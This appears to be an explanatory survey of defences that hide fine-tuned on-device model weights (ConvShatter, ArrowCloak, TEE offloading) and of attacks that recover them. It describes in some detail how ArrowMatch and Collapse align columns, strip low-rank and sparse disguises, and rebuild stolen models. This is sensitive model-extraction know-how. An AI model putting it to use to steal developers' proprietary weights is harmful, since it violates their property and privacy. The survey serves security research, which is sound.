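Many language models on phones and laptops are made by fine-tuning a public model on private data, so the architecture is known and only the new weights are secret. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could protect these weights, but it is slow and has little memory. A common compromise is to disguise the weights, run the large multiplications on the graphics processor, and correct the results in the TEE.

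The simplest way to disguise a weight matrix is to scale and reorder its columns. Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the weight columns are (1, 2) and (3, 4), so the correct results are 5 and 11. The developer multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 0.5, then swaps them. The graphics processor now has the columns (1.5, 2) and (2, 4) and returns 5.5 and 10. The TEE swaps the results back, divides them by 2 and 0.5, and gets 5 and 11. DynaMO scales weights in a similar way but leaves the correction in the app, where an attacker can record it.

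Adding a completely random matrix to the weights would hide them much better, but the TEE would then have to multiply the input by that matrix to remove its effect, which takes as long as the original multiplication. The added matrix must therefore have a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries or a low rank, which an attacker can exploit.

### How MirageNet splits its filters

Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, combine mixing and reordering to protect image networks. Their method, ConvShatter, replaces each filter *W*ᵢ in a layer with a damaged filter

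*B*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ − (*c*₁*P*₁ + *c*₂*P*₂ + …)

Here the *P*s are random filters shared by the whole layer, and the *c*s are secret numbers that stay in the TEE. The graphics processor applies the damaged filters, the shared filters and some decoys in shuffled order. The method also shuffles the channels within each filter and adds a random mask to the input. The TEE later subtracts the mask's effect.

Suppose two original filters would give 10 and 7 at one point in the picture. The shared filters give 2 and 8 there, a decoy gives 5, and the secret numbers are 1 and 0.5. The shared part is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so the damaged filters give 4 and 1. The TEE ignores the decoy and adds 6 to each, which restores 10 and 7. It calculates the shared part only once for all the filters in the layer, so the correction takes little computation.

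ConvShatter did not change the accuracy of any of the four networks tested. On AlexNet, the system processed 71 percent as many pictures per second with ConvShatter as it did without obfuscation, compared with 56 percent for GroupCover, an earlier method. Zheng and colleagues compared attackers who used the network's weights with attackers who could only query it. The first group's copies were 2.6 times as accurate as the second's when the weights were unprotected, 1.14 times as accurate with GroupCover, and 0.56 times as accurate with ConvShatter. A sensible attacker would ignore weights that made the copy worse, so a ratio below 1 means no more protection than a ratio of 1.

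The example also suggests a weakness. The original results differ by 3, and so do the damaged ones. Every filter in the layer loses the same shared part, so subtracting one damaged filter from another gives the exact difference between the two originals, apart from the shuffled channels. An attacker could compare these differences with those in a public network. This is an inference from the published algorithm, and the paper does not report such an attack. The paper also gives a more general formula with separate secret numbers for each filter, which would remove this weakness but add overhead.

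### Matching columns to the public model

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so each secret column still points in almost the same direction as the corresponding public one. Wang, Dong and colleagues use this in *Game of Arrows*. Their attack, ArrowMatch, compares directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles.

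Suppose a public column is (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 4.2). The developer multiplies it by 10 and moves it, so the attacker finds (31, 42) without knowing its original position. Its similarity to (3, 4) is more than 0.999, while its similarity to another public column, (4, −3), is about −0.01, so the attacker can tell where it belongs. The attacker then shrinks it to the length of the public column to get about (2.97, 4.02), and corrects the remaining error by training on a small set of labelled examples.

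As with Smart App Attack, the attacker can get most of what they need from the public original model. ArrowMatch works against scaling and reordering, but added matrices interfere with it.

### How Collapse removes the other disguises

In September 2026, a separate team from the one behind ModelObfuscator extended the attack to these added matrices. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the weight changes in seven published defences all fit one formula:

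*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

*S* is a matrix with few non-zero entries, *L* has low rank, *D* scales the columns and Π reorders them. The seven include ArrowCloak, which Wang, Dong and colleagues had proposed to protect against ArrowMatch.

Their attack, Collapse, assumes that the device's owner can record everything outside the TEE. The owner also knows the public model and has labelled examples amounting to at most 1 percent of the original training data. Many of these defences regularly choose new secret values, so the attacker can record several disguised versions of the same weights. The attack has three stages:

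1. **Align the columns.** The attacker takes *k* columns from each of two versions and calculates the rank of the combined set. If both sets come from the same original columns, the rank is *k* + 2*r*, where *r* is the rank of *L*. Each mismatched column adds one. With *k* = 32 and *r* = 2, a perfect match gives 36 and a single mismatch gives 37, so the attacker can swap columns until the sets match.
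2. **Remove the low-rank matrix.** Different groups of columns have only the directions of *L* in common. The attacker finds these directions by comparing groups, then uses four aligned versions to subtract *L*.
3. **Match the public model.** The attacker restores the original order by direction, as in ArrowMatch. Entries that differ unusually from the public model probably belong to *S*, so the attacker replaces them with public values. Training on the labelled examples corrects the remaining errors.

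In three runs on the language model BERT-Base, the attack aligned every column, recovered *L* with 99.97 percent similarity and restored the order perfectly. It also found more than 99 percent of the entries that *S* changed. The next table gives the stolen models' average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy after training |
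|---|---|
| The real weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse | 90.0–90.6% |
| The public model | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights, used directly | 39.6–41.1% |

In the last row, an attacker who trains directly on the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them, which helps explain why such defences looked strong. But this result is weak evidence of how well they resist an attacker who removes the disguise first. Choosing new secret values more often can make that attack easier, because each refresh gives the attacker another version to compare.

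### A stronger disguise and its limits

Zhou and colleagues propose a defence in which each visible column is a weighted sum of two original columns, so it no longer points in the direction of either. It also mixes the rows in a similar way and changes the input to match. The mixing matrices have few non-zero entries, so the TEE can undo their effect quickly.

Against this defence, Collapse reached an average accuracy of 62.2 percent, about the same as starting from the public model. But on one task with the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack reached 66.9 percent, compared with 51.2 percent from the public model, so the disguised weights may still have helped.

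The researchers tested only the original attack, not one adapted to counter the mixing, and they claim no formal guarantee. An adapted attack seems possible. If the defence mixed only columns, an attacker could search for the pair of public columns whose mixture best matches each visible column, and a layer with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs. Mixing the rows makes this harder, but how much harder is unknown.

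### Running the whole network in a TEE

Keeping the whole network inside the TEE removes the need to disguise the weights, but it is slower. In tests on Intel SGX, *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) ran image networks 4 to 11 times faster by masking the users' data and sending the multiplications to a graphics processor than by running everything in the TEE. Slalom does not hide the weights, so a system that also disguised them would gain less speed.

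It's hard to say how much less, because the Collapse paper doesn't report how long a whole network takes inside the TEE. In its prototype, one of BERT-Base's twelve blocks took 903 milliseconds with the new defence and 923 with ArrowCloak, for an input of 768 tokens. The graphics processor worked for only 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and preparing, transferring and correcting the data took the rest. A block this size needs about 6 billion multiplications, which an ordinary server processor can do in well under a second. For small models, the disguise may therefore be no faster than using the TEE alone. Larger models should benefit more, because the number of multiplications grows faster than the amount of data to transfer.

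Some newer graphics processors have their own trusted execution environment (TEE). In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested whole language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips and found that the protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7 percent. Disguising weights is therefore hard to justify on servers with such chips, but many phones and laptops lack equivalent protection.
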